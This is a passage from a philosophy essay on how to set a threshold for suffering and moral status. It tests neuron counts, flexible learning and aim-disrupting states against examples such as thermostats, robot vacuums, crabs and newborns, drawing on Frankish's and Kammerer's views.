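Illusionists' opponents, who think pain has an awful feel, have a ready answer to the grounding question, and it applies to any system with that feel, however simple. But they can't observe whether a thermostat or a crab has it. Frankish compares this with locating economic value in a hidden essence only loosely connected with prices. They also have no obvious reason to think that complexity produces the feel, so if they set a threshold, they would face the charge of renaming the problem. Illusionists can find out which reactions a crab has, but they need to argue that those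 reactions are what matters.

Kammerer prefers to base ethics on desires. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it doesn't stop. We can describe wanting by what it does, so we don't have to rely on introspection. But the trivialization problem reappears, because on some views even bacteria value some conditions and not others. Kammerer accepts a scale that runs from such crude desires up to human caring, which involves wanting something to flourish and wanting to keep wanting this. He advises against looking for a new property that divides creatures into those that matter and those that don't. A defender of a threshold has to ignore this advice, but she can still use his explanation of why pain is bad.

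### A test for a substantive threshold

A threshold does more than rename the trivialization problem if it meets three conditions:

- We can find out whether a system passes it without first deciding whether the system suffers.
- It helps explain why clear cases of suffering are bad.
- It excludes simple devices because they lack the very thing that explains the badness.

The last condition is meant to rule out thresholds added only to exclude unwanted cases. Without it, someone could start with a good explanation of why pain is bad, notice that it applies to some small robot, and exclude the robot by requiring at least a million neurons, even though that requirement has nothing to do with the explanation.

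A threshold based only on neuron count, such as 100,000 neurons, would include fruit flies but exclude the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It meets the first condition because we can count neurons without deciding what suffers. But a woman with a kidney stone has practically the same number of neurons as she did when she was comfortable a week earlier, so the number can't explain what is bad about her present state. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, yet people born without a cerebellum can feel pain. A neuron count would also exclude c1000, the machine with all the functions of an injured dog, only because its parts aren't neurons. At best, the number of neurons is a sign that a brain is large enough to do whatever matters.

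Flexible learning, such as the unlimited associative learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed as a marker of consciousness, is a better candidate. Experimenters can test for it without assuming that an animal suffers. It also has some connection with pain, since one function of pain is to teach animals what to avoid. But learning doesn't explain why pain is bad for the animal that has it. Piotr forgets his hour of agony by morning and learns nothing from it, and a dying patient may have no future in which to use what the pain taught. Their pain still seems terrible. Animals also learn flexibly about food and safe places without anything bad happening to them. A threshold of flexible learning would exclude the thermostat, but the thermostat's inability to learn flexibly isn't what makes its state harmless. Flexible learning too is better understood as a sign of suffering.

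The third candidate is a state that interferes with several of a system's other aims, changes which of them come first, and continues until something relieves it. Here, a system has an aim if it pursues something and tries other means when the usual ones fail. Researchers could look for this state in an animal or a machine by comparing what it does with and without an injury. A dog with a broken leg, for example, stops playing, leaves its food and ignores its owner. The controllers in the earlier series reached a state of this kind at about c440, where damage took over attention, memory and planning.

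This candidate also explains much of what is bad about a kidney stone. The woman can't work, read or talk to her children, and she wants above all for the pain to stop. The explanation combines Frankish's list of reactions with Kammerer's point about frustrated desires. The ordinary thermostat has at most one aim, to keep the room at 20°, so a cold room doesn't keep it from pursuing any others. The candidate therefore excludes the thermostat for the same reason it counts the kidney stone as bad.

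The candidate needs some repair, however. Having a baby disrupts and reorganizes parents' aims for years, and so does falling in love, but neither is in itself a form of suffering. The defender should add that the system tries to end the state. This addition brings the candidate closer to Kammerer's view and fits pain well. It fits severe depression less well, because a depressed person may have stopped trying to end it. Perhaps it is enough that she would want it to end if she could still want things, but a machine could meet that kind of condition in many trivial ways.

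The regress argument also applies to this candidate. When a robot vacuum cleaner runs low on power, it stops cleaning and heads for its charging dock, trying another route if a chair blocks the way. It has at least two aims, and low power makes it put charging ahead of cleaning until the battery is full. The comparison with chess is more useful here than it was for "complex enough", because we can say what the robot has too little of. Low power interrupts its cleaning for an hour, but the robot has no other projects to be spoiled, no thoughts to be occupied and no dread of the next time. More of these effects would make its state worse for it, just as better moves would make the two-line program better at chess.

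The defender still has to decide how to measure the disruption. If she counts how many aims the state disrupts, a newborn with colic suffers very little, because it has few aims. If she measures the share of a system's aims that are disrupted, the newborn suffers a great deal, but so does the vacuum cleaner, whose only other aim has to wait. She could use the number of aims to decide whether a system suffers at all and the share to decide how much. But a newborn wants little more than milk, warmth, sleep and company, and the vacuum cleaner already has two aims, a clean floor and a full battery. It would be strange if the whole moral difference between them came from two extra aims.

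A better answer is that the newborn's distress has much more extensive effects than the robot's. It changes her heart rate, hormones, sleep and response to being fed or held, and these changes affect one another. This is closer to Frankish's account, and it makes the requirement harder for a toy to meet. We still face the placement question of how many such effects are enough. But the threshold now specifies which effects matter, so we can ask how much of each a crab or a robot has without first deciding whether it suffers.

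Someone could accept all this and still ask why disrupted aims should matter morally. Kammerer suggests that when a creature wants something, that thing starts to matter to it. The defender can therefore connect disrupted aims to how well a creature's life goes. A state that ruins everything a creature is trying to do is already bad for the creature, whereas the colour of Helmut's neighbours' eyes made no difference to how well their lives went. Claiming that other people should care takes a further moral step, but people take the same step when they help a stranger with a kidney stone.
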